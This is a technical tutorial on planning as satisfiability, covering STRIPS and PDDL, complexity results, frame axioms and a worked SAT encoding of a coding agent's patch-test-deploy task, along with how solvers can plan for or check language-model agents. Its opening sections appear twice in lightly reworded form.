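# Planning as satisfiability, and its use with language-model agents

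## Planning problems, satisfiability and language-model agents

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Planning as satisfiability is one method for doing this. A program encodes the question "is there a plan of at most *n* steps?" as a formula of propositional logic, and a second program, a SAT solver, searches for truth values for the variables that make the formula true. Any solution it finds describes a plan. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed the method in 1992, long before language models could call software tools. But a tool call is much like a step in a plan, because it works only under certain conditions and changes some things while leaving the rest unchanged.

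### Facts, actions and goals

*PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) uses a small example from the planning researcher Edwin Pednault. A dictionary and a briefcase are at home, with a paycheck in the briefcase. The owner wants the dictionary and the briefcase at the office but the paycheck at home. The owner can achieve this by taking the paycheck out, putting the dictionary in and then moving the briefcase to the office. Moving the briefcase first would take the paycheck to the office too.

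A formal description of the problem starts with facts, which are statements about the world that are true or false at a given time, such as "the dictionary is in the briefcase". A state gives every fact a value. The briefcase problem has eight facts: six for location, since each of the three objects has two possible places, and two for whether the dictionary and the paycheck are in the briefcase. This allows 2⁸ = 256 states, but only 18 can occur, because each object is in exactly one place and anything in the briefcase is where the briefcase is.

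The initial state specifies the value of every fact. An action's preconditions must hold before it can be taken, and its effects are the facts it makes true or false. For example, moving the briefcase from home to the office has the precondition that the briefcase is at home. The goal is a condition on the final state and usually leaves many facts unspecified. *Planning and SAT* (Rintanen, 2021) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that can be executed in order from the initial state and that ends in a state satisfying the goal.

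In the simplest descriptions an action's effects are the same wherever it is applicable, and one line of set notation covers everything an action does. Filipe and Behnke (2026), in *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad*, treat a state *s* as the set of facts that are true in it. An action *a* is applicable if all its preconditions are in *s*, and the next state is

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

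where del(*a*) holds the facts that the action makes false and add(*a*) the facts that it makes true. A fact on neither list keeps its value.

This kind of planning is called classical planning, and it makes strong assumptions. The planner has complete information about the initial state, each action has exactly one outcome in any given state, and only the actions in the plan change the world. Under these assumptions, a program can work out the whole plan before the first action, and whoever carries it out never needs to observe the world along the way. Many real tasks violate at least one of these assumptions, and researchers have extended the method to cover some of those cases.

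### STRIPS and PDDL

The two lists of effects come from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program for controlling a robot. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) gave each action a name, a precondition formula, an add list and a delete list. Researchers still use the term "STRIPS planning" for problems in this simple form.

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is its descendant. A committee wrote the first version for a planning competition in 1998, so that different planners could run on the same problems. A PDDL description has a domain part, which lists the kinds of facts and actions, and a problem part, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In the briefcase problem, the goal is `(and (at B office) (at D office) (at P home))`. Actions have parameters, so one description of "move the briefcase from ?m to ?l" works for any pair of places. Grounding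 replaces such a description with one copy for every combination of objects.

Ghallab and colleagues meant PDDL to express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what effects they have, so they left out advice on how to search for a plan. A translator can therefore turn a PDDL file into logical clauses, and a planner that searches through states can use the same file. ICAPS, the main conference series on automated planning, describes PDDL as the standard language for planning domains. Later versions added numbers, durations and optional goals.

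### Clauses and satisfiability

A propositional formula combines variables, each of them true or false, by means of "and", "or" and "not". SAT solvers take formulas in one fixed shape. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is an "or" of literals, and the formula is an "and" of clauses, so every clause has to be true. Let *t* stand for "the owner takes the paycheck out now", *m* for "the owner moves the briefcase now" and *d* for "the dictionary is in the briefcase". Then

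$$(t \lor m) \land (\lnot t \lor \lnot m) \land (\lnot m \lor d)$$

is a formula of three clauses. The owner does at least one of the two things, does not do both, and moves the briefcase only if the dictionary is inside.

Three of the eight possible assignments satisfy it: *t* true and *m* false with either value of *d*, or *t* false with *m* and *d* both true. If we add a fourth clause, ¬*t*, only the last of these satisfies the formula. If we also add ¬*d*, no assignment does, and the formula is unsatisfiable. A SAT solver returns a satisfying assignment or reports that there is none. Checking every assignment is impractical for more than a few dozen variables, since each extra variable doubles the number of assignments, so solvers use much more efficient methods.

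### How the length bound makes planning fit

Planning in general is harder than SAT, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with input size, however long it takes. SAT is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For SAT, that proof is the satisfying assignment.

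Bylander's argument that planning needs only modest memory relies on repeatedly halving the plan. To find out whether some plan of up to *N* steps leads from one state to another, the computer tries every state as the halfway point and checks each half in the same way, allowing it *N*/2 steps. The halving ends after about log₂ *N* rounds, so the computer has to hold only about that many states in memory at once. With *k* facts there are 2ᵏ states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so *N* need not exceed 2ᵏ − 1 and the number of rounds is about *k*. The running time, however, is astronomical.

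Plans can get that long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with *k* discs takes at least 2ᵏ − 1 moves. The puzzle with twenty discs has a very short description, but its shortest plan has 1,048,575 steps.

In *Pushing the Envelope* (1996), Kautz and Selman explain that a PSPACE-complete planning problem can be restated as an NP-complete one because the hardness result holds only when plans may be exponentially long. A planning formula contains a separate copy of every fact for every time step, so the briefcase problem needs four copies, one for the start and one after each of three actions, and the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs needs more than a million. If the plan's length is polynomial in the size of the problem, so is the formula's. The plan is then the short proof that NP requires,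 because a computer can execute it step by step and check whether it reaches the goal. Rintanen observes that most classes of planning problems do have plans of polynomial length, though this describes the problems people tend to pose, and the Tower of Hanoi is an exception.

The bound on plan length has to be small to make planning easier. Bylander also considered the question "is there a plan of at most *k* steps?", with *k* as part of the input, and found it just as hard as planning without a limit, because *k* can be set so high that it rules nothing out. For a problem with 100 facts, a 31-digit number is high enough, and it can be written on one line.

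The bound has a price. If the formula for *n* steps is unsatisfiable, then no plan of up to *n* steps exists, but a longer one might. To rule out every plan in this way, someone would have to go up to the longest plan that could possibly be needed, which for the briefcase is at most 255 steps and for 100 facts is out of reach. (Knowing that only 18 briefcase states can come about brings the 255 down to 17, so a little knowledge of the problem can help a great deal.)

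Plans get long when actions undo the effects of earlier actions. Bylander showed that if no action makes a fact false, the shortest plan has no more steps than there are facts, and the planning problem is in NP. Simplifying individual actions helps little, since planning remains PSPACE-complete even when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. For actions with one precondition and one effect, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* that the problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows whether it is also in NP, and they ran a SAT solver on small instances to look for evidence.

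### From proof to satisfying assignment

Planning research had used logic for more than twenty years before 1992, but in a different role. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, treated a plan as a by-product of a proof. In a simple example, an object starts at *b*. One axiom states that pushing it from *b* to *c* leads to a state in which it is at *c*, and a second states the same for *c* and *d*. Green's program, QA3, proved the theorem "there is a state in which the object is at *d*" by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction, while keeping track of which state would serve as the answer. The result was a nested expression in which the push from *b* to *c* was applied to the initial state, and the push from *c* to *d* was applied to the state that followed. Reading the expression from the inside out gives the plan.

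Green's prover mixed the search through possible states with the search for proofs about any one state, which Nilsson and Fikes judged grossly inefficient. They also objected that it needed an explicit axiom for everything an action leaves unchanged, for instance that boxes stay put when the robot moves. This is the frame problem. STRIPS therefore used theorem proving only within a single state, to test whether an action was applicable or the goal had been reached, and left the rest to a specialised search procedure. Most later planners followed that pattern, and many researchers concluded that general-purpose logical methods were no good for planning.

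Green's program checked whether the goal follows from the axioms. Kautz and Selman also used logic, but their program fixes a number of time steps, writes the initial state, the rules for actions and the goal as clauses, and checks whether all the clauses can be true together. An assignment that satisfies them is a plan, because it specifies whether each action happens at each step. Green had used first-order logic, a richer logic with statements about all objects or all states. Kautz and Selman argued that the failures of the 1970s had shown that theorem proving in this logic scales badly, but not that planning needs its own algorithms.

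In planning as satisfiability, the solver treats clauses about the start and the goal alike, so it need not work forwards from one or backwards from the other. A conclusion about the middle of the plan can narrow the options both before and after it. Extra rules are also easy to add. For example, the rule that every pickup is immediately followed by a stack takes one line of logic but is quite hard to express in STRIPS.

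However, planning as satisfiability needs stronger axioms than planning by theorem proving. Suppose the axioms omit the rule that the dictionary stays where it is unless somebody moves it. A theorem prover then fails to prove some things that are true, and may miss a plan. A SAT solver can assign the dictionary any location that satisfies the goal, so it returns an invalid plan, one step shorter, in which the dictionary gets to the office without anyone moving it.

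Planning as satisfiability made little impression at first. Kautz (2006), in *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability*, recalls that its original purpose was to generate interesting test problems for SAT solvers, and that it did not look like a practical way to plan. In 1996, better encodings and faster solvers made it competitive with the specialised planners of the time.

### Agents and solvers

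A language-model agent is a language model that acts in several steps by calling tools and reading their results. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a short definition from Hannah Moran of Anthropic: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". The loop is ordinary code, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness builds the prompts, calls the tools and tracks the state of the task without human intervention.

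*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of an agent, as a system that chooses each action in light of its earlier calls and what it observed after them. Many systems that their makers call agentic don't meet this definition, because they reason at length and deliver a complete answer without ever observing the result. In principle, an agent can do at least as well as a system that writes out a whole plan, since with enough calls it can fetch the task description, write the same plan and carry it out. In the paper's tests, however, every model did worse when acting step by step. The best system that wrote out whole plans succeeded on 78% of the solvable tasks, while none that acted step by step succeeded on more than 40%. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite,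 a small and now old model, so I would not read these percentages as a measure of the strongest current models.

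## Planning problems, satisfiability and language-model agents

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. In one method, planning as satisfiability, a program writes the question "is there a plan of at most *n* steps?" as a formula of propositional logic, and a second program, called a SAT solver, looks for a way to make that formula true. Any solution it finds gives a plan. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed the method in 1992, long before language models could call software tools. But a tool call is much like a step in a plan, because it works only under certain conditions and changes some things while leaving the rest alone.

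### Facts, actions and goals

*PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the manual of a language for planning problems, includes an example that goes back to the researcher Edwin Pednault. A dictionary and a briefcase containing a paycheck are at home. The owner wants the dictionary and the briefcase at the office but the paycheck at home. One plan that works is to take the paycheck out, put the dictionary in and then move the briefcase. If the owner moves the briefcase first, the paycheck goes with it.

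A formal description of the problem starts from facts, which are statements about the world that are true or false at a given time ("the dictionary is in the briefcase"). A state assigns true or false to every fact. The briefcase problem has eight facts: six for location, one for each of the three objects at each of the two places, and two for whether the dictionary and the paycheck are in the briefcase. Eight facts give 2⁸ = 256 combinations of values, but only 18 of these states can occur, because nothing can be in two places at once and anything in the briefcase is where the briefcase is.

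The initial state fixes the value of every fact. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For example, moving a briefcase from home to the office requires the briefcase to be at home. The goal is a condition on the final state and usually leaves many facts unspecified. In *Planning and SAT*, Rintanen (2021) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that can be executed in order from the initial state and that ends in a state satisfying the goal.

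In the simplest descriptions an action has the same effects wherever it is applicable, and one line of set notation covers everything it does. Filipe and Behnke (2026), in *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad*, treat a state *s* as the set of facts that are true in it. An action *a* is applicable if all its preconditions are in *s*, and the next state is

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

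where del(*a*) holds the facts that the action makes false and add(*a*) the facts that it makes true. A fact on neither list keeps its value.

This kind of planning is called classical planning, and it rests on strong assumptions. The planner has a complete description of the initial state, each action has exactly one outcome in any given state, and only the actions in the plan change the world. A program can therefore work out the whole plan before execution starts, and whoever carries it out doesn't need to observe the world along the way. Many real tasks break at least one of these assumptions, and researchers have extended the method to cover some of those cases.

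### STRIPS and PDDL

The two lists of effects come from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program for controlling a robot. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes each action by a name, a precondition formula, an add list and a delete list. Researchers still call problems in this simple form "STRIPS planning" problems.

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is its descendant. A committee wrote PDDL's 1998 manual for a planning competition, so that different planners could run on the same problems. A PDDL description has a domain part, which lists the kinds of facts and actions, and a problem part, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In the briefcase problem, the goal is `(and (at B office) (at D office) (at P home))`. Actions have parameters, so one description of moving the briefcase covers any pair of places. Grounding replaces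 each such description with one copy for every combination of objects.

Ghallab and colleagues meant PDDL to express only the "physics" of a domain (what is possible and what follows from it) and deliberately left out advice on how to search for a plan. This lets users translate the same file into logical clauses or give it to a planner that searches through states. ICAPS, the main conference series on automated planning, describes PDDL as the standard language for planning domains. Later versions added numbers, durations and optional goals.

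### Clauses and satisfiability

A propositional formula combines variables, each of them true or false, by means of "and", "or" and "not". SAT solvers take formulas in one fixed shape. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is an "or" of literals, and the formula is an "and" of clauses, so every clause has to be true. Let *t* stand for "the owner takes the paycheck out now", *m* for "the owner moves the briefcase now" and *d* for "the dictionary is in the briefcase". Then

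$$(t \lor m) \land (\lnot t \lor \lnot m) \land (\lnot m \lor d)$$

is a formula of three clauses. The owner does at least one of the two things, does not do both, and moves the briefcase only if the dictionary is inside.

Three of the eight possible assignments satisfy it: *t* true and *m* false with either value of *d*, or *t* false with *m* and *d* both true. Adding a fourth clause, ¬*t*, would leave only the last of these. Adding ¬*d* as a fifth would make the formula unsatisfiable, since no assignment would be left. A SAT solver returns a satisfying assignment or reports that there is none. Checking every assignment is impractical for large formulas because each extra variable doubles the number of assignments, so solvers use much better methods.

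### Why a bound on length makes the reduction possible

Planning in general is harder than SAT, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class. SAT is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For SAT, that proof is a satisfying assignment.

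Bylander argues that planning needs only modest memory. To check whether some plan of up to *N* steps leads from one state to another, a computer can try every state as the halfway point and check each half the same way, allowing *N*/2 steps for each. The halving ends after about log₂ *N* rounds, so the computer has to hold only about that many states in memory at once. With $f$ facts there are $2^f$ states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so *N* need not exceed $2^f - 1$ and the number of rounds is about $f$. The running time, however, is astronomical.

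Plans can get that long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with $k$ discs takes at least $2^k - 1$ moves. A puzzle with twenty discs has a short description, but its shortest plan has 1,048,575 steps.

In *Pushing the Envelope* (1996), Kautz and Selman explain how planning, a PSPACE-complete problem, can be restated as an NP-complete one. They point out that the hardness result holds only when solutions may be exponentially long. A typical planning formula contains a separate copy of every fact for every time step. The briefcase problem needs four copies, one for the start and one after each of three actions, while the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs needs more than a million. If the plan's length is polynomial in the size of the problem, so is the formula's. The plan is then the short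 proof that NP requires, because a computer can execute it step by step and check whether it reaches the goal. Rintanen observes that most classes of planning problems people tend to pose do have plans of polynomial length, though the Tower of Hanoi is an exception.

The bound also has to be small. Bylander found that deciding whether there is a plan of at most *n* steps, with *n* as part of the input, is just as hard as planning without a limit. This is because *n* can be set so high that it rules nothing out. For a problem with 100 facts, a number of only 31 digits is high enough.

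There is a price for all this. If the formula for *n* steps is unsatisfiable, then no plan of up to *n* steps exists, but a longer one might. To rule out every plan in this way, someone would have to go up to the greatest length that a shortest plan could have, which for the briefcase is at most 255 steps and for 100 facts is out of reach. (Knowing that only 18 briefcase states can come about brings the 255 down to 17, so a little knowledge of the problem can help a great deal.)

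Plans get long when actions undo the effects of earlier ones. Bylander showed that if no action makes a fact false, the shortest plan has no more steps than there are facts, and the problem drops into NP. Simplifying individual actions helps surprisingly little, since planning stays PSPACE-complete even when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. For actions with one precondition and one effect, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* that the problem is NP-hard but that nobody knows whether it is in NP. They ran a SAT solver on small instances to investigate this.

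### From proof to satisfying assignment

Planning research had used logic for more than twenty years before 1992, but in a different role. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, treated a plan as a by-product of a proof. Suppose an object is at place *b*. One axiom states that pushing it from *b* to *c* leads to a state in which it is at *c*, and a second axiom states the same for *c* and *d*. Green's program, QA3, tried to prove the theorem "there is a state in which the object is at *d*" by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction, while keeping track of which state would serve as the answer. In simplified form, the answer was push(*c*, *d*, push(*b*, *c*, *s*₁)), where *s*₁ is the initial state. Read from the inside out, this gives the plan of pushing the object from *b* to *c* and then from *c* to *d*.

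Nilsson and Fikes objected that Green's prover mixed the search through possible states with the search for proofs about any one state, which they judged grossly inefficient. They also objected that it needed explicit axioms for whatever an action leaves unchanged, for instance that boxes stay put when the robot moves, a difficulty known as the frame problem. STRIPS therefore used theorem proving only within a single state, to test whether an action was applicable or the goal already held, and left the rest to a separate search procedure. Most later planners followed that pattern, and a belief spread that general theorem-proving methods were unsuitable for planning.

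Like Green, Kautz and Selman expressed planning problems in logic, but they tested for satisfiability instead of testing whether the goal follows from the axioms. They fixed a number of time steps, wrote the initial state, the rules for actions and the goal as clauses, and tested whether all the clauses can be true together. A satisfying assignment is a plan because it specifies what happens at every step. Kautz and Selman thought the failures of the 1970s had shown only that theorem proving scales badly in first-order logic, the richer logic that Green used, which allows statements about all objects or all states. They did not think those failures meant that planning needed its own algorithms.

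The solver's input doesn't mark which clauses describe the start and which describe the goal, so the solver need not work forwards from one or backwards from the other. A conclusion about the middle of the plan can limit the possible actions both earlier and later. Extra rules are also easy to add. For example, "every pickup is immediately followed by a stack" takes a single line of logic but is quite hard to express in STRIPS.

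Planning as satisfiability needs stronger axioms than planning by theorem proving. Suppose the axioms omit the rule that a dictionary stays where it is unless somebody moves it. A theorem prover then fails to prove some true statements and may miss a plan. A SAT solver can place the dictionary at the office without anyone moving it, and so return an invalid plan that leaves out that step.

Planning as satisfiability made little impression at first. Kautz (2006) recalls in *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability* that it was originally meant to generate interesting SAT problems and did not look like a practical way to plan. In 1996, better encodings and faster solvers made it competitive with the specialised planners of the time.

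### Agents and solvers

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in several steps by calling tools and reading their results. Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic put it more briefly: "Agents are models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The loop is ordinary code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness builds the prompts, calls the tools and tracks the state of the task without human intervention.

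*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent chooses each action based on its earlier calls and what it observed after them. This excludes many systems described as agentic, which reason internally, deliver an answer and never observe the result. In principle, working step by step can only help, because an agent with enough calls can fetch the task description, write the same complete plan and then carry it out. In the paper's tests, however, every model did worse this way. The best system that wrote out whole plans succeeded on 78% of the solvable tasks, while none that acted step by step succeeded on more than 40%. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and now old, so these percentages are a poor guide to the strongest current models.

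A solver can find the plan for a language-model agent, check a plan that the agent proposes, or supply test tasks with known answers. When the solver finds the plan, the language model only has to describe the problem. In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026), a language model receives a task in ordinary language and is prompted to write a Python program that passes the hard rules and the preferences to a SAT or MaxSAT solver (MaxSAT is SAT with optional clauses). In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), language-model agents write and revise a PDDL description, an existing planner solves it, and another language model translates the plan into ordinary language. A plan produced this way is correct for the description, but the description may not match what the user meant.

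A program can check a finished plan without search by executing it in the action model and testing whether each action's preconditions hold when it is applied and whether the goal holds at the end. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) checks preconditions while the language model is writing the plan. Any token that would lead to an inapplicable action gets probability zero, and the language model ranks the remaining continuations. Every complete plan is therefore executable according to the PDDL model, but preconditions missing from that model are not checked.

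Planning problems are attractive as test tasks because their correct answers can be established reliably. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 tasks in prose, each with a PDDL model that the tested systems never saw, and scored each successful plan by dividing the length of the shortest plan by the length of the submitted one. Ten of the tasks have no solution, and the systems recognised this in fewer than 10% of episodes. Proving that a task has no solution is awkward with SAT alone, because a single unsatisfiable formula is proof only if its horizon, the number of steps it allows, is long enough to include a plan if one exists.

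## Writing a planning problem as clauses

In 1992, Kautz and Selman gave the first systematic recipe for writing a planning problem as clauses. It is called the linear encoding because each solution is a sequence of actions, one per time step. Kautz, McAllester and Selman (1996), in *Encoding Plans in Propositional Logic*, restated it for any problem in STRIPS form. Much of the recipe rules out what they call "unintended models", satisfying assignments that match no real plan, such as one in which the dictionary reaches the office by itself. Leaving out one family of clauses at a time shows what each family is for.

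### A coding agent's problem

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug and deploy the result. Three facts describe the situation: P (the bug is fixed), T (the tests pass on the current code) and D (the current code is deployed). At the start only T is true, since the existing tests don't cover the bug. The goal is to make P and D true. The agent has three actions.

| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
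|---|---|---|---|
| patch | nothing | P | T, D |
| test | P | T | nothing |
| deploy | T | D | nothing |

Patching makes T and D false because nobody has tested or deployed the new code yet. The test action runs a suite that includes a new test for the bug, so it can succeed only on fixed code.

The encoding has one variable for each fact at each time and one for each action in each step. P₀ stands for "the bug is fixed at time 0", and patch₀ for "the agent patches in step 0", which runs from time 0 to time 1. A horizon of 3 needs four copies of each fact and three of each action, or 21 variables in total. Kvarnström's lecture slides, *Planning by Translation to Propositional Satisfiability* (2018), build such a formula piece by piece, starting with no clauses, when every assignment is a solution. The coding agent's formula therefore starts with 2²¹ = 2,097,152 solutions, and the clauses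 have to eliminate all but one.

### The start and the goal

The initial state takes three clauses of one literal each: ¬P₀, T₀ and ¬D₀. The negative ones are easy to forget, because a PDDL file normally lists only the true facts, and any fact not listed counts as false. A SAT solver, however, can give an unconstrained variable either value. If the encoding omits ¬P₀, the solver can set P₀ to true and return a plan with one action, deploy, which ships the bug. If the encoding also omits ¬D₀, the solver can set D₀ to true as well and return an empty plan.

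Kautz and colleagues observe that in STRIPS, reading a missing fact as "unknown" instead of "false" gives the same plans, because STRIPS preconditions never require a fact to be false. Leaving a variable open in the clauses does not represent an unknown fact in the same way. A plan for an unknown starting state has to work whichever value the fact turns out to have, while a SAT solver needs only one value that works. Similarly, if an action has uncertain outcomes, the solver needs only one outcome that reaches the goal. In Kvarnström's example, a coin shows heads and the goal is tails, and the solver returns "toss the coin" with tails as the outcome.

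Each fact the goal requires becomes one clause, for the final time only. With a horizon of 3, these clauses are P₃ and D₃. Without them, any sequence of actions the agent could carry out would be a solution, including doing nothing.

### What actions need and what they change

An action variable implies that the action's preconditions hold when the step begins and its effects hold when the step ends. For deploying in step 0, with precondition T and effect D, the clauses are ¬deploy₀ ∨ T₀ and ¬deploy₀ ∨ D₁.

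Without the precondition clauses, the formula for horizon 2 has the solution patch, deploy, which releases untested code. People used to planning by theorem proving could easily make this error, because a natural axiom there has the form "if the preconditions hold and the action happens, the effects follow". Such an axiom doesn't specify what happens when the preconditions fail. *Planning as Satisfiability*, Racey's slide presentation of the 1992 paper, lists an action that occurs despite false preconditions among its "anomalous models". The linear encoding rules out such models by making each action imply its preconditions.

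Without the effect clauses, horizon 2 allows deploy, patch, because nothing then makes D false when the code changes.

### Facts that stay the same

The clauses so far constrain only the facts that an action mentions. If the encoding stops there, the formula for horizon 1 has a solution in which the agent does nothing and P₁ and D₁ are true anyway. Omitting even one frame axiom can allow an invalid plan. Without the axiom that prevents T from becoming true by itself, the horizon-3 formula allows patch, wait, deploy, where the tests start to pass while the agent is idle. With all the other clause families in place, adding the frame axioms reduces the number of assignments that satisfy the horizon-3 formula from 613 to 1.

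There are two ways to write these axioms. The 1992 encoding used classical frame axioms, which go back to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes in 1969 and list what each action leaves alone. Testing leaves D alone, which takes two clauses:

$$(\lnot \text{test}_0 \lor \lnot D_0 \lor D_1) \land (\lnot \text{test}_0 \lor D_0 \lor \lnot D_1)$$

The first clause keeps D true if it was true, and the second keeps it false if it was false. Testing also leaves P unchanged, and deploying leaves P and T unchanged. Each of these four cases needs two clauses, so each step has eight. Patching needs none because it changes all three facts.

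Every classical axiom begins with an action, so none applies to a step without one. Ernst, Millstein and Weld (1997), in *Automatic SAT-Compilation of Planning Problems*, point out that the facts can then take arbitrary values at the next time. To prevent this, the encoding adds a clause for each step that requires at least one action, such as patch₀ ∨ test₀ ∨ deploy₀. A plan must then have exactly as many actions as the formula has steps. To allow shorter plans, the linear encoding includes a "null" action with no preconditions or effects. This action needs six frame axioms of its own.

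Explanatory frame axioms start from the fact instead. If D was false and is now true, the agent must have deployed:

$$D_0 \lor \lnot D_1 \lor \text{deploy}_0$$

The same clause also keeps D false whenever the agent doesn't deploy. Haas and Schubert had proposed axioms of this kind in the late 1980s for planning in first-order logic, and Kautz and colleagues built them into the linear encoding. If no action happens at a step, nothing can explain a change, so every fact keeps its value. The encoding therefore needs neither the null action nor the clause that requires an action.

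Each fact has two explanatory axioms per step, one for becoming true and one for becoming false, so the coding agent problem has six. In total, the 1992 version of the problem has 28 clauses per step and the explanatory version has 16. The gap widens in larger problems because the number of classical axioms grows with the number of facts times the number of actions, while the number of explanatory axioms grows only with the number of facts.

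A weakness of explanatory axioms is that each one must list every possible cause of a change. Suppose a programmer adds a fourth action, redeploy, that also makes D true, but forgets to add it to the axiom above. The effect clause for redeploy then requires D to become true, while the frame axiom forbids this unless the agent deploys in the same step, and a step can hold only one action. So the agent can never use redeploy to get undeployed code live, and the solver gives no warning. A classical axiom about testing stays correct however many actions someone adds.

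### One action per step

The last family of clauses forbids any two actions in the same step, for instance ¬test₀ ∨ ¬deploy₀. The coding agent's problem doesn't need these clauses. Without them, a second solution appears at horizon 3, in which the agent tests again in the same step as it deploys. This is still a valid plan, because the agent can do the two actions in either order.

Other problems allow two actions in the same step that cannot legally run in either order. In an example from Ernst and colleagues, one action needs X and makes Y true, while the other needs Y to be false and makes X false. For instance, a merge action might lock the main line of the code and require a branch to exist, while a cleanup action might delete the branch and require the main line to be unlocked. Both sets of preconditions hold at the start of the step, and the effects don't contradict each other, so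 the goal "main line locked, branch gone" has a satisfying assignment. But it has no plan, because whichever action runs first blocks the other.

With classical frame axioms this can't happen, even without the clauses that forbid pairs. Suppose the agent tests and deploys in the same step while D is false. The axioms for testing keep D false, but deploying makes it true, which is a contradiction. As Ernst and colleagues explain, two actions can share a step under these axioms only if each alone would lead to the same next state, so a program that reads off the plan can drop either one. Explanatory axioms are more permissive, so they also suit plans that put several compatible actions into one step.

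### The whole formula and its solution

These are the clauses for step 0, with explanatory frame axioms and at most one action per step.

| Family | Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | ¬test₀ ∨ P₀ | testing needs fixed code |
| | ¬deploy₀ ∨ T₀ | deploying needs passing tests |
| Effects | ¬patch₀ ∨ P₁ | patching fixes the bug |
| | ¬patch₀ ∨ ¬T₁ | patched code is untested |
| | ¬patch₀ ∨ ¬D₁ | patched code is not yet deployed |
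| | ¬test₀ ∨ T₁ | after testing, the tests pass |
| | ¬deploy₀ ∨ D₁ | after deploying, the current code is live |
| Frame axioms | P₀ ∨ ¬P₁ ∨ patch₀ | only patching makes P true |
| | ¬P₀ ∨ P₁ | nothing makes P false |
| | T₀ ∨ ¬T₁ ∨ test₀ | only testing makes T true |
| | ¬T₀ ∨ T₁ ∨ patch₀ | only patching makes T false |
| | D₀ ∨ ¬D₁ ∨ deploy₀ | only deploying makes D true |
| | ¬D₀ ∨ D₁ ∨ patch₀ | only patching makes D false |
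| One action | ¬patch₀ ∨ ¬test₀ | no patching and testing together |
| | ¬patch₀ ∨ ¬deploy₀ | no patching and deploying together |
| | ¬test₀ ∨ ¬deploy₀ | no testing and deploying together |

Every later step has the same 16 clauses with higher indices. Horizon 2 therefore has 37 clauses over 15 variables: 32 for the two steps, three for the initial state and two for the goal.

That formula is unsatisfiable. P is false at the start, and only patching makes it true. If the agent patches in step 1, D is false at time 2 and the goal fails. If it patches in step 0, T and D are both false at time 1. D then can't become true by time 2, because only deploying makes it true, and deploying in step 1 requires T to be true at time 1.

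With a horizon of 3, the formula has 53 clauses over 21 variables and exactly one solution. Because T and D are both false after the last patch, the agent still has to test and then deploy. This takes two of the three steps, so the patch must happen in step 0.

| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | false | true | true | true |
| T | true | false | true | true |
| D | false | false | false | true |
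| Action in the next step | patch | test | deploy | |

A program reads off the plan by listing the true action variables in time order. The fact variables aren't needed for this, but their values can be used to predict what the agent should observe after each action.

In DIMACS, the usual file format for SAT solvers, each variable is a positive integer, a minus sign negates it and a zero ends the clause. In this example, P₀ to P₃ are 1 to 4, T₀ to T₃ are 5 to 8, and D₀ to D₃ are 9 to 12. The three patch variables are 13 to 15, the three test variables are 16 to 18, and the three deploy variables are 19 to 21. The clause ¬deploy₂ ∨ T₂ becomes the line `-21 7 0`. In the solver's answer, the only positive numbers above 12 are 13, 17 and 21, which stand for patch₀, test₁ and deploy₂.

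### Why the formula is correct

Kautz and colleagues require that, for every planning problem and every horizon *n*, a correct encoding gives a formula that is satisfiable if and only if the problem has a plan of at most *n* actions. They also want the encoding to be "constructive", meaning that a program can extract a plan from any satisfying assignment in polynomial time. Rintanen gives the corresponding theorem for plans of exactly *t* actions, because that formula requires an action in every step.

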